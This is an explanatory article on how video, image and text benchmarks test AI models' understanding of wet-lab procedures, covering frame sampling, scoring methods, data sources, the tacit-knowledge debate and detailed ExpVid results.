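# Video benchmarks of laboratory procedures: what they can and cannot show about an AI model's lab competence

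## What is a video benchmark of laboratory work, and how is it scored?

A video benchmark of laboratory work is a fixed set of experiment recordings, questions about them, and reference answers that researchers use to score AI models. The models are multimodal, meaning they take images or video as well as text, and they answer in text. Most of the recordings come from wet labs, where people or machines handle liquids, chemicals or living material. Researchers build these tests because they hope such models will one day document a scientist's work, check it as it happens, or direct a robot that does it.

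### One small experiment and six questions about it

Wet-lab work follows a protocol, the written list of steps, materials and amounts for an experiment. A short protocol for washing cells might run like this:

1. Put a fresh tip on the pipette.
2. Draw 200 microlitres of liquid with cells in it from tube A.
3. Release it into tube B, which holds clean salt solution.
4. Close tube B and turn it over five times to mix.
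5. Spin tube B in the centrifuge for five minutes.

A pipette is a hand-held device that draws up and releases a set volume; 200 microlitres is about four drops. The centrifuge spins the tube so fast that the cells collect in a small lump at the bottom, called the pellet. A procedural error, which is a departure from the protocol or from good technique, can happen at any step. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* gives the examples of someone in a hurry skipping a step, adding a chemical that is too warm or too cold, or using a dirty pipette tip. Such errors can go unnoticed and still ruin the experiment.

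A recording of someone carrying out these five steps could support all the common kinds of question.

| Kind | Question for the model | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Which tool is the person using? A: pipette. B: syringe. C: dropper. D: burette. | A |
| Step order | In which order did the person work? A: draw, release, mix, spin. B: draw, release, spin, mix. C: draw, mix, release, spin. D: mix, draw, release, spin. | A |
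| Missing step | Which of the five steps is absent from this recording? | 4 |
| Prediction | The clip stops once the liquid is in tube B. Which of the five steps comes next? | 4 |
| Error detection | Compare the recording with the protocol. What went wrong, and when? | At 12 seconds the person drew from tube A with a used tip |
| Open answer | After the spin, tube B is still cloudy and has no pellet. What should the person do now? | Spin it again, longer or faster, before removing any liquid |

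The wrong options in the recognition question come from *ExpVid* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 7,800 questions on published experiment videos. Its instructions call for wrong options that look like the right answer, do the same job, or are often confused with it. Much of a question's difficulty comes from these options, because telling a pipette from a hammer would show very little about a model's lab competence.

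### How a model receives a recording

A multimodal model typically joins an encoder that processes images to a language model that interprets and produces text (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025, *LabOS*). In these tests, the model receives only a limited number of still images, which software picks from the video and passes on in time order. This is called frame sampling. *BEAKER*, a chemistry benchmark (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), divides each video into equal segments and takes the middle frame of each. It takes 8 frames from a four-second clip, 32 from a clip of about 50 seconds, and 128 from a film of about nine minutes. Xu and colleagues likewise use 8 frames for single-step clips and 32 for longer segments. These clips and segments average 10.1 and 39.5 seconds respectively, according to Shanghai AI Laboratory's *ExpVid* slides.

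Whether that is enough depends on how long the event in question lasts. *FineBio* (Yagi, Ohashi and colleagues, 2024) splits filmed experiments into three layers: the protocol, its steps, and the "atomic operations" of the hands that make up each step. Drawing up a sample with a pipette, for example, takes five operations: take the pipette, press the plunger, insert the tip into the tube, release the plunger, and withdraw the tip. Steps lasted 14.3 seconds on average and hand operations 0.91 seconds.

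Sampling 32 frames from 50 seconds of video puts them about 1.6 seconds apart. A step of average length appears in about nine frames, but a hand operation of average length has about a 42% chance of appearing in none. Cutting a nine-minute film down to 128 frames widens the gap to 4.2 seconds and raises that chance to nearly 80%. A change of pipette tip can easily fall into a gap of that size, and the model can then only guess whether the tip is fresh or used.

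Even a frame from the right moment may not show which action is taking place. A still of a thumb on a plunger looks much the same whether the thumb is going down or coming up. Yagi and colleagues point out that the same push leads to collecting liquid if it comes before the pipette enters the vessel, and to injecting liquid if it comes after.

The frames also carry no sound, and the prompts that Lin and colleagues use tell the model to answer from the frames alone. Sound has to be removed from narrated films because the narrator names each step, but this also removes cues such as the rattle of a badly balanced centrifuge or the beep of a timer. Xu and colleagues shrink every frame to 224 by 224 pixels, about a fortieth of the pixels in a full-HD picture. This gives every model the same resolution but makes the volume on a pipette's dial hard to read.

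### From answers to scores

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest to score because accuracy is the share of right answers. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options. Of the 300 multiple-choice questions on still images from Lin and colleagues, 56 have two options, 27 have three and 217 have four, so guessing would get 30.4% right on average. Prediction questions in *ExpVid* offer every step of the experiment as an option, and one printed example lists 44 steps, which puts chance near 2%. A score of 20% would therefore be worse than chance on four-option questions but far better than chance on questions with 44 options.

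Researchers often add a human baseline, the score of people who take the same test. How to interpret it depends on who those people were. Xu and colleagues recruited 15 undergraduates without specialist training, while Lin and colleagues recruited three chemistry experts, so saying that a model scored above the human baseline would be a modest claim for the first benchmark and a strong one for the second.

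Some questions require a list. A model might have to name which steps of the protocol a clip contains, and Xu and colleagues score such lists with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = number of steps in both lists ÷ number of different steps in either list

Suppose the clip contains steps 2, 3 and 4, and the model answers 3, 4, 5. The two lists share two steps (3 and 4) and contain four different steps between them (2, 3, 4 and 5), so the score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. In this plain form the index ignores order, so the answer 4, 3, 2 would earn full marks.

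The same arithmetic can be applied to time, where it is called intersection over union (IoU). Zou, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PhysLab*, a set of filmed physics experiments, compute the IoU for each action and average the results. If mixing lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model places it from 12 to 24, the two spans share 8 seconds out of 14, and the score is 0.57. Results can depend heavily on how much overlap counts as a hit. Yagi and colleagues tested how well a model found steps, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed steps and false finds. The model scored 97.4 when a 10% overlap was enough and 73.4 when they required 75%.

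Overlap is also used to score action grounding, in which a model gives coordinates for where in the image to act and along what path. In *BEAKER*, the model gives a single point. The scorers draw a box around it, the same size as the experts' box around the correct spot, and divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. If the target is a valve tip 20 pixels square and the model's point is 10 pixels to the side of its centre, the boxes share 200 pixels out of 600, for a score of 0.33. The same 10-pixel miss on a flask 200 pixels square scores 0.90. A low score on a small part can therefore mean either that the model chose the wrong place or that it came close to a very small target.

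Thin objects cause the same problem. *LabWorld* (2026) measures how much the outline of a pipette reconstructed from video overlaps with its true outline, and small errors in position or angle greatly reduce the overlap. On ten pipetting videos, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a mean overlap of 0.156 in October 2026, and even the paper's purpose-built system reached only 0.501.

Paths need a different measure. Lin and colleagues use the discrete Fréchet distance. Imagine two people who walk the two paths from start to finish, never turning back, and who pace themselves to stay as close together as they can; the distance is the widest gap that they cannot avoid. With *d* as the average distance, in fractions of the picture's size, the score is

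100 × e^(−*d*/0.40)

An average gap of a tenth of the picture earns 78 points. A gap of four tenths still earns 37, though a path that inaccurate would be useless for steering a robot arm among glassware. A path score of 37 is therefore not comparable to a multiple-choice score of 37%.

Free-text answers need a judge to score them. For fill-in-the-blank questions, Xu and colleagues use a small language model, Phi-3-mini, to compare each filled-in blank with the reference answer. Lin and colleagues used six chemists, who accepted synonyms and rejected vague answers. Chemists are slower and more expensive, but a small model may well accept a vague answer or reject an unfamiliar synonym, which changes the score even though the tested model is the same.

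Longer answers are usually marked against a rubric, a written guide to what earns which mark. Cong and colleagues had models reconstruct a protocol from a recording or list the errors in it. Five human experts marked the results from 0 to 5, and GPT-5 marked them separately with the same rubric. *LabOPBench* (2026) has a separate rubric for each question. Under such a rubric, an answer about the cloudy tube above might gain marks for recognising that the cells are still suspended and for proposing to spin the tube again, and lose marks for proposing to pour off the liquid.

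A method that takes less work is to count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. *LabRobFail* (2026), which deals with failures of laboratory robots, scores proposed corrections with BLEU and ROUGE-L, two measures of how closely the wording matches. These measures are a poor fit for laboratory advice. If the reference is "change the tip for the next tube", the answer "keep the tip for the next tube" matches six of the seven words but means the opposite.

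### Where the footage comes from

The videos in *ExpVid* and the longer clips in *BEAKER* come from JoVE, the Journal of Visualized Experiments, which publishes peer-reviewed protocols as edited, narrated films. *ExpVid* uses 390 of them, 30 from each of 13 disciplines. The pictures are clear, and each film comes with a paper that experts can check answers against. But the films are made to show a procedure done properly, so they are a poor source of examples of mistakes, and a film of about eight minutes has to leave out most of the waiting.

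Body-worn cameras give egocentric video, filmed from the point of view of the person doing the work. LabSuperVision, a benchmark from Cong and colleagues, has more than 200 sessions recorded with smart glasses and action cameras. Most last 2 to 10 minutes, and some last as long as 45. The footage is close to what an assistant in smart glasses would receive, including moments when a hand hides the tube. The data card for the public release, *LSV*, describes some of the procedural errors as deliberate. That makes the reference answers reliable, though an acted mistake may be easier to spot than a real one.

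Staged sessions give up more realism in exchange for control. For *FineBio*, 32 people performed mock experiments in front of five fixed cameras while wearing a sixth on their heads. They used distilled water in place of real chemicals, skipped the waiting, and used a distinctive tube rack in place of the machine that copies DNA. When someone made a mistake that couldn't be fixed or took steps in the wrong order, the team filmed the trial again. Zou and colleagues instead filmed university students doing physics experiments without help and kept their errors.

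The least staged footage is in *ProBio* (Cui, Gong and colleagues, 2023), which recorded a molecular biology laboratory around the clock with ten mounted cameras. The researchers cut more than 700 hours of video to 180.6 by removing empty scenes, conversations and note-taking.

Simulation requires no physical laboratory. In *Pipette* (2026), a platform for wet-lab robotics, a user builds a three-dimensional scene with a robot arm, places virtual cameras above it and on the robot's wrist, and defines what counts as success. Unlike a recording, a simulated scene can form a closed loop, in which the model's output changes what happens next and the model must respond to the result. However, how realistically a simulated liquid behaves depends on how accurately its programmers have modeled it.

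### From labelled data sets to question sets

Computer-vision researchers filmed laboratory work before anyone asked general models questions about the videos. The early collections were small or loosely described. Yagi and colleagues mention BioVL, which has 16 first-person videos, and Ego4D, a much larger collection that includes 25 hours of laboratory work but has only coarse narration.

*ProBio* was motivated by a practical problem with written protocols. They leave out tacit knowledge, the things experienced people take for granted, such as how to turn over a culture medium after adding yeast, and the experiment fails for people who don't know them. Cui and colleagues had experienced researchers add the missing detail to 13 common experiments, then labelled about 10.7 hours of video in detail, with 48 kinds of object and 21 verbs. The two tasks are to track which transparent liquid is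 in which container and to recognise actions with the protocol as a guide. The second is hard because adding a buffer and adding water involve the same movements.

*FineBio* followed in February 2024 with 14.5 hours of experiments, 3,541 labelled steps and 50,659 labelled hand operations. Yagi and colleagues trained models on 22 of the participants and tested them on other participants. The best model assigned the right step to 90.2% of frames. They note that the fixed order of steps helped this model, but it still confused adding wash buffer with adding ethanol.

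Such models choose from a fixed list of labels (32 kinds of step for *FineBio*) and cannot take questions in ordinary language. General multimodal models can, and their arrival changed the tests. *ExpVid* and LabSuperVision, both from October 2025, test commercial and open models without first training them on the benchmark. For *ExpVid*, language models drafted most of the questions and experts corrected them. *BEAKER*, from November 2026, has 1,000 questions that people wrote without AI help, partly because questions drafted by a model may favour that model.

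Benchmarks and training sets sometimes share footage. *LabInstruct* (2026), in which models must generate a video of a procedure from a first image and an instruction, takes some of its reference videos from *FineBio* and *ExpVid*. Cong and colleagues used *FineBio* and JoVE films to train their own laboratory model. The questions and answers in *BEAKER* were new, but Lin and colleagues cannot rule out that the models they tested had been trained on some of the JoVE films.

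## Why test on recordings and not on text alone?

Written questions about laboratory work cost less to make and mark than questions about recordings, and models now do very well on some of the hardest. The case for recordings is that whoever wrote the question has already done part of the work for the model. To ask why tube B is still cloudy after centrifugation, the writer has to notice the cloudiness and decide that it matters more than everything else in view. A model that answers correctly knows what the cloudiness means but may not be able to notice it unprompted, which it would have to do first at the bench.

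### What written tests measure

LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks that Laurent and colleagues released in 2024, includes questions on protocols. In a typical question, the model reads a procedure with a deliberate mistake and a description of the poor result, then has to identify the change that would fix it. OpenAI tests its own models on a version without answer options. It reports that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% in early 2026, compared with 54% for human experts.

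Models score well above human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories and includes images in some questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored about 61%, against 21.6% for experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model's score excludes questions it refused and comes from a version with some safety filters switched off, so it measures what the model knows rather than what an ordinary user would get. Justen (2025) had already found, in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, that OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as experts on the text-only part.

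Such questions go beyond textbook facts. SecureBio calls the virology test its flagship benchmark of tacit knowledge because its questions call for the kind of advice an experienced colleague would give. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal describes another written test, drawn from thousands of real experiments because a textbook can explain a gene-editing method but cannot teach anyone what to do when the cells die. For *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues had experts write 750 tasks because most biology benchmarks use narrow knowledge questions, while real research is often ambiguous.

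Text can even test whether a model can put steps in the right order. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) reports that models asked to plan wet-lab experiments in writing often left out steps or put them in the wrong order. So a model that fails to spot a missing step in a video may have interpreted the footage correctly but lacked the knowledge that the step belonged there.

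### What a question gives away

A written question about a used pipette tip has to mention that the tip is used, so the model doesn't have to notice this itself, which is the hardest part of the task. In a recording, the tip is one detail among hundreds, and the moment that shows it is used may last less than a second.

In *LabBench* (unrelated to LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) give an idea of how much this help matters. They took 20 decisions from the archives of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. For each one, they gave an AI agent the records that existed at the time, but not the laboratory's conclusions, and asked for the next step without pointing to the evidence that mattered. They marked each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

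In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Conventional exam questions often contain such hints, so the same agents would have looked considerably better on them. The sample is small, with 20 tasks and one run of each, and the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra is 34% to 48%.

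These agents also had the advantage of working from records in which someone had already chosen what to include. A video of the same work would include what nobody thought worth writing down, along with much that was irrelevant. The gap between what an agent knows and what it notices is probably wider with video, although *LabBench* does not test this.

### Who needs a model that can see?

The need to test on recordings is clearest for an assistant that watches a person at work. People who realise that they have used a dirty tip can change it themselves. They need help with the errors they miss, and they cannot type a question about those. The assistant must also spot these errors in time, because a warning is of very little use after the contaminated cells have gone into the incubator.

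Whether a model that works with robots needs to be tested on recordings depends on which decisions it makes. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed recipes for making protein without living cells, machines carried them out, and the model received the results. The cost of the protein fell by 40%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). The system tried more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). A model can do this job from measurements alone, since the machines do the handling. But a model that guides a robot arm towards a flask someone has just moved needs to know where the flask is, and a written protocol doesn't contain that information.

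The remaining use is to assess what a model could help people do, including those who intend harm. AI companies run such assessments before release, mostly with questions and answers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists tests of protocol questions and troubleshooting among its biological evaluations. These tests measure the advice a model gives to someone who can describe a problem, but not whether it could watch a beginner through a phone camera and correct their technique. If models can do that, an assessment based on text alone will underestimate the help they offer.

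### Still images as a middle option

Photographs avoid part of the problem with text because the model has to find the relevant observation itself. They also cost much less than video because researchers can use images that laboratories already produce. In 2026, three benchmarks used photographs to test current models.

BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI published on 6 November, contains 100 routine tasks that OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, took from real experiments. The model receives raw data such as microscope images, instrument readings, photographs of bacterial colonies, and images of gels, in which pieces of DNA separate by size into bands. It has to read the data, find errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built on figures from scientific papers may miss the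 failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday work, because scientists select those figures for publication.

GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%, both at high reasoning effort. DeepTech深科技 describes two of the newer model's mistakes. In one task, it correctly told two band patterns apart but matched them to the wrong samples, and so picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. The first mistake was in reasoning about an image the model had read correctly, while the second was in reading the image.

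*VIALS-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis' independent run of a benchmark by the company Handshake AI, focuses on reliability. It has 161 tasks on scientific images, and models may use software to enlarge, crop and measure the images. Each model attempts every task three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%. Requiring three right answers greatly lowers some models' scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi K3.1 Pro solved only 45% on all three attempts.

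One task asks for the size of a protein that appears as a faint spot on a gel, with the number 22 printed beside it. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly. Grok 4.7 looked at 20 views of the image and drew reference lines but got the answer wrong, apparently because it measured the printed label's position instead of the spot's. This mistake would be hard to catch from the written answer alone because the measurements look careful.

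*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three, with 1,116 questions on chemistry, biology and materials science. Of the 28 models tested, Gemini 4 Argon did best, scoring 54.9%. About a third of a typical model's failures were errors in reading an image precisely, such as taking the wrong value from a curve. In about another fifth, the model relied on what is usually true and overlooked what the picture showed.

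Han and colleagues also ran an ablation, repeating the test without the images. Accuracy fell for every model, by 14.5 percentage points on average, from about 35.5% to 21%. The images therefore matter, but the models still got about a fifth of the questions right without them, even though the team had tried to weed out questions that the text alone could answer. The models said that the picture was missing and declined to give a concrete answer in only 9.2% of replies to the image-free test, perhaps partly because the instructions asked for an answer. A correct answer to a question with a picture is therefore weak evidence that the model used the picture.

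The best scores on the three benchmarks (66.7%, 64% and 54.9%) are not comparable because BioBasicsBench gives partial credit, VIALS-AA requires three correct answers in a row, and *Science Edge Evaluation* marks a single answer right or wrong. On all three, the best models still score well below full marks on images that laboratories produce every day.

### What a photograph leaves out

Most laboratory photographs show a result. A scientist can see from a gel without bands that the reaction failed, but not whether someone forgot the enzyme, left it at room temperature too long, or didn't mix the tube. A recording of the previous hour could show which of these happened.

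A photograph does not show the order of steps or how long each one took. Two clear liquids in one tube look the same whichever went in first, though the order may decide whether a reaction works. A tube on ice looks the same whether it has been there for two minutes or twenty. Technique is harder still to recover. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* lists the position of the tip, the thickness of the liquid, and the speed of drawing and releasing it among the factors that decide whether pipetting succeeds. A photograph can show where the tip is, but seeing the speed takes several frames.

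A photograph of the result also comes too late to prevent the error. An assistant can use a photograph of the gel to explain why a day's work was lost, but it might have prevented the loss if it had watched the pipetting.

If frame sampling reduces a ten-minute procedure to eight frames, the model receives something close to a set of still photos. A benchmark that uses videos therefore does not necessarily test understanding of movement.

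### Could a good description do the same job?

A sceptic could still argue that an adviser needs no video as long as someone supplies the facts. That seems right for improving a protocol, which is mostly a matter of knowledge and reasoning. Scientists get useful advice by email from colleagues who have never seen their bench, and models can give such advice too. Changes that GPT-5 proposed made one laboratory method of copying DNA 79 times as efficient, according to OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025).

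The argument is much less convincing when the person asking is a beginner. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from a 2025 trial in which novices did laboratory tasks with the help of language models or with the internet alone. The models of the time handled poorly written prompts far worse than 2026 models do, so part of the problem with relying on a user's description has gone. But even a model that reads prompts well can't recover a fact that the prompt leaves out, and a beginner often doesn't know which facts matter.

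Some researchers test the objection by replacing the video with written captions. If the score does not drop, the captions contained everything the model needed. The test does not show whether a person at the bench would have written those captions, because the caption writers had time to watch the video carefully.

Video also costs more, since a model may have to process 128 frames instead of the single image in a question about a photograph. But the choice of model matters at least as much. In Artificial Analysis' test, the cost per task ranged from $0.02 to $1.77. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, but Opus cost about thirty times as much. Cost is therefore a weak reason to avoid video in a benchmark of a few hundred clips, but a stronger reason not to use an assistant that would have to watch all day.

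The more serious complaint is that recordings add noise. A video contains more to misread, and extra information can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Han and colleagues gave eleven models tools for searching the web and, in most cases, for analysing the images with code. They attributed 708 corrected answers to the tools, but also 250 new errors. The most common cause of the new errors was failing to combine the tools' results with the original evidence. The best score rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%.

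A low video score can come from poor vision, missing knowledge, or confusion from too much detail. Researchers can use text tests to separate these causes, so the tests are useful even to people who care only about video. They ask the same question twice, once with the recording and once with the key observation written out. A model that fails both versions lacks the knowledge, while one that fails only the video version has trouble finding or seeing the evidence.

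### How much does tacit knowledge matter?

Video does not record some laboratory know-how. Olvera describes biologists who adjust the pressure of their thumb on a pipette by feel, and who notice the faint smell of a contaminated culture before it looks wrong under a microscope. Neither a written test nor a video can capture this fully. But many of the other examples in the same essay are visible: a solution that is slightly too cloudy, a bubble that throws off a reading, the angle of a tip in a tube. The limits of video are a reason not to rely on it alone, but they are little reason to prefer text, which includes the smell or the bubble only if someone mentions it.

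The importance of such know-how is disputed, mainly among people who study whether AI could help someone misuse biology. Olvera considers it the main obstacle to such misuse. Protocols have been public for decades, yet biologists still learn by apprenticeship, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to pipette properly. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both money and trained microbiologists, but its attempted biological attack harmed no one. On this view, most tests of AI models measure written knowledge, although the difficulty is in carrying out the work.

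Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Some of it is judgement that experts could put into words but usually don't, and some is muscle memory. Thousands of school and university students enter biology competitions each year, which suggests that basic skills can be learned quickly. Many protocols also tolerate clumsy work. A reader of Olvera's essay who had worked with DNA similarly said that ordinary coordination is enough to handle most solutions, and that first-year chemistry students learn to spot the bubble.

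The first two columns below give the skills and learning times from Jia and colleagues. The third is an inference about which kind of test could reveal each skill.

| Skill | Time to learn | Where a test could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without | Video, except for what the hand feels |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months | Video; text for the planning |
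| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Often a photograph |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years | Mostly text and data |
| Diagnosing failures that no manual covers | Years | Text and data, sometimes video of what led up to them |

Each side of the dispute supports video benchmarks only in part. If Jia and colleagues are right, video best tests skills that a person can learn in weeks, while the judgement that takes years to develop shows up largely in text and data. If Olvera is right, physical execution matters more, and so does watching it, but a camera cannot capture part of what matters. The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, and Olvera expects automated laboratories to take over much of the hands-on skill eventually.

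The 2025 trial offers some evidence that beginners fail partly because they use the wrong materials or method. Active Site, which ran the trial, saw a considerable gap between what digital benchmarks suggested and what models achieved in the wet lab, and poor manual skill seemed an obvious explanation. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a list and then join them. By the original count, 56 people with access to a language model requested the right pieces and only 12 ended up with the right product, a success rate of 21% at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a method that could work, which raises the success rate at the bench to as much as 41%.

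Much of the failure therefore began with a choice made at a computer. A written test could have exposed the models' bad advice on that choice, while a video of the bench might have shown people pipetting the wrong DNA correctly. A recording might have helped with the 17 people who had everything right on paper and still failed.

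## What do models understand of published experiment videos?

JoVE's polished videos are about the easiest laboratory footage for a model to understand. Two benchmarks from October 2025 test how well models understand such videos. *ExpVid* (Xu et al., 2025) mostly tests whether models can tell what happens on screen, while *SciVideoBench* (Deng, Yang et al., 2025) tests whether they can explain why the researchers take a step and what would change if it failed.

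The best models of 2025 recognised most actions and usually picked the right order of steps. But they named only about half of the tools and materials correctly, and did little better than guessing when they had to find a missing step.

### How *ExpVid* turns narration into questions

Xu and colleagues started with 15,789 JoVE films. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, rated each transcript for gaps, clarity and whether it covered a whole experiment, and 5,879 films passed. They then dropped unusually short and long films and those that mostly showed computer screens, and experts picked the final 390. The selection favours films in which the narrator describes every step clearly, so the scores may not hold for messier footage.

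The ten tasks fall into three levels. Level 1 uses clips of about ten seconds, each matching one sentence of narration, and covers materials, tools, quantities and operations. To make a tool question, DeepSeek-R1 took the tool's name from the narrator's sentence, and a second model described the picture to check that the tool was visible. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote three wrong options, and an expert accepted, corrected or rejected the question.

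Level 2 uses segments of 20 to 60 seconds that contain several steps. DeepSeek-R1 divided the narration into segments and listed the steps in each. Level 3 uses whole films. GPT-5 summarised the findings of each film's accompanying paper, and experts wrote questions with several blanks to fill. About 50 people checked the questions, spending roughly 40 minutes on each film and its paper, then 6 to 18 minutes on each question.

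This is an efficient way to produce thousands of questions, but the right answer to a question about tools or materials is whatever the narrator called the item, and the model cannot hear the narrator. One printed question has both "Hamilton syringe" and "gas-tight syringe" as answer choices, although the brand Hamilton sells many gas-tight syringes. Another has both "plastic bag" and "ziplock bag".

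The quantity questions are fairer because the answer is in the picture. In one, a shaker's display reads 0.5 with a factor of 100, so the speed is 50 revolutions per minute. In another, a plate has three rows of four wells, so the answer is 12.

### Results on the ten tasks

Xu and colleagues published results for 19 models in October 2025 and for 20 in the version they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The table gives the ICLR figures, and all the models in it date from 2025. Scores are percentages, except for listing steps, where the score is the Jaccard index times 100.

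| Task | Questions | Guessing | Untrained people | GPT-5 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the material | 1,266 | 25 | 15.9 | 37.8 | 50.7 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Name the tool | 1,130 | 25 | 17.5 | 51.6 | 53.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Read or count a quantity | 701 | 25 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 73.2 (InternVL3-78B) |
| Recognise the operation | 938 | 25 | 55.5 | 71.9 | 80.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Choose the order of steps | 739 | 25 | 69.8 | 85.1 | 87.1 (InternVL3-78B) |
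| List the steps shown | 750 | – | 31.2 | 66.9 | 66.9 (GPT-5) |
| Find the missing step | 748 | 19.3 | 45.6 | 26.8 | 27.2 (GLM-4.5V) |
| Choose the next step | 748 | 2.2 | 21.8 | 51.8 | 51.8 (GPT-5) |
| Fill in blanks: analysis | 390 | – | – | 55.4 | 55.4 (GPT-5) |
| Fill in blanks: discovery | 390 | – | – | 57.4 | 57.4 (GPT-5) |

Models recognised operations better than tools or materials. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recognised 80.8% of operations but only 53.1% of tools and 45.9% of materials. Some of that gap probably comes from the questions, because operations have everyday names such as sifting, stirring and pouring, while the name of a tool or material can depend on a brand or preparation method that the video doesn't show.

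Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on operations fell from 80.8% to 74.4% when it reasoned at length before answering. Xu and colleagues examined cases where reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. In one video, researchers preparing to vaporise a solution of isoprene put the needle into the flask before they heat it. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the order right when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it chose the reverse order on the grounds that heating the flask before inserting the needle would be more efficient. An assistant that regularly made this mistake would be of little use for checking a protocol, because it would miss departures from the expected order.

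On level 3, GPT-5 filled in 56.4% of the blanks correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.9%. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, since it also wrote the summaries that the question writers worked from. Many blanks also require knowledge that the video can't supply. For example, the answers to a question about how industrial chemicals move through wheat include the phloem, the tissue that carries sugars through the plant, and the Casparian strip, a waterproof band in the root. A model could know both terms from general botany or from having read the paper. However, three small open models scored close to zero on level 3 without any frames.

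### One flask, four questions

GPT-5's results differ most between choosing the order of steps (85.1%) and finding the missing one (26.8%). Xu and colleagues print an example that helps to explain why, because they use the same segment of film for all four level-2 tasks. It shows the end of a 63-step chemical procedure, in slightly simplified wording:

- Step 60: cover the flask and refrigerate it overnight so that more solid forms.
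- Step 61: collect the solid by vacuum filtration.
- Step 62: use a fine or medium filter funnel for the filtration.
- Step 63: wash the solid twice with cold ether.

The ordering question offers four sequences. One collects the solid before the night in the refrigerator, another filters before that night, and a third washes the solid before collecting it. Only the remaining sequence makes sense, so a chemist could answer without the video. Many ordering questions seem to be answerable this way, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.6% on them without seeing any frames. GPT-5's score of 85.1% is therefore weak evidence that it followed the video.

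In a much better test of recognition, the model receives a list of all 63 steps and has to pick out the four that appear in the video. GPT-5 scored 66.9 on this task, more than twice the untrained people's score.

For the next-step question, the film stops before the wash, and the model again chooses from all 63 steps. The list is in order, so a model that recognises step 62 only has to answer with the next number, which takes less foresight than the question seems to require. GPT-5 answered correctly about half the time, far above chance. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, scored 0.3%, despite scoring 86.3% on ordering. A score below chance suggests a consistent error, such as giving the last step shown instead of the one after it.

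### Where the missing step goes missing

For the missing-step question, the model is given a list of four steps and a video in which one of them does not happen. In the example, the answer is step 61.

Xu and colleagues removed that step from the footage, not from the list. The description of the method is ambiguous on this point, but the model receives the complete list, with the missing step among the options, so the question has an answer only if the footage lacks the step. A caption below the example confirms the removal.

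Unanswerable questions therefore do not explain the low scores. But the edited video only lacks footage of a step that the researchers did carry out. When someone at the bench really skips a step, the rest of the recording shows the consequences. If nobody filters the mixture, for example, there is no solid to wash. In the edited video, the next shot shows solid ready for washing, and everything that follows suggests that the mixture was filtered.

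Another problem with the example is that steps 61 and 62 describe the same filtration, so the film may well show someone filtering even after the cut. The cuts also follow the timing of the narration, which may not match the picture to the second.

GPT-5's 26.8% is thus a poor estimate of how often it would notice a person skipping a step. It could do better at the bench, where a skipped step leaves traces, or worse, because it would not be told that exactly one step is missing. Benchmarks with staged errors come closer to that situation.

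The result still shows a weakness in the models. To find the missing step, a model has to check every item on a short list against the video, and the best of the 20 models scored only eight points above guessing. The undergraduates scored 45.6%, and this is the only task on which they beat every model. The task takes patience and ordinary eyesight but little technical vocabulary. The undergraduates may also have watched the normal video, while the models received 32 small frames.

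### What "above human" means here

Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models clearly outperform their human baseline, the 15 undergraduates without specialist training. On level 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 60.2% and the undergraduates 37.6%. On level 2, GPT-5 averaged 57.5% and the undergraduates 42.1%.

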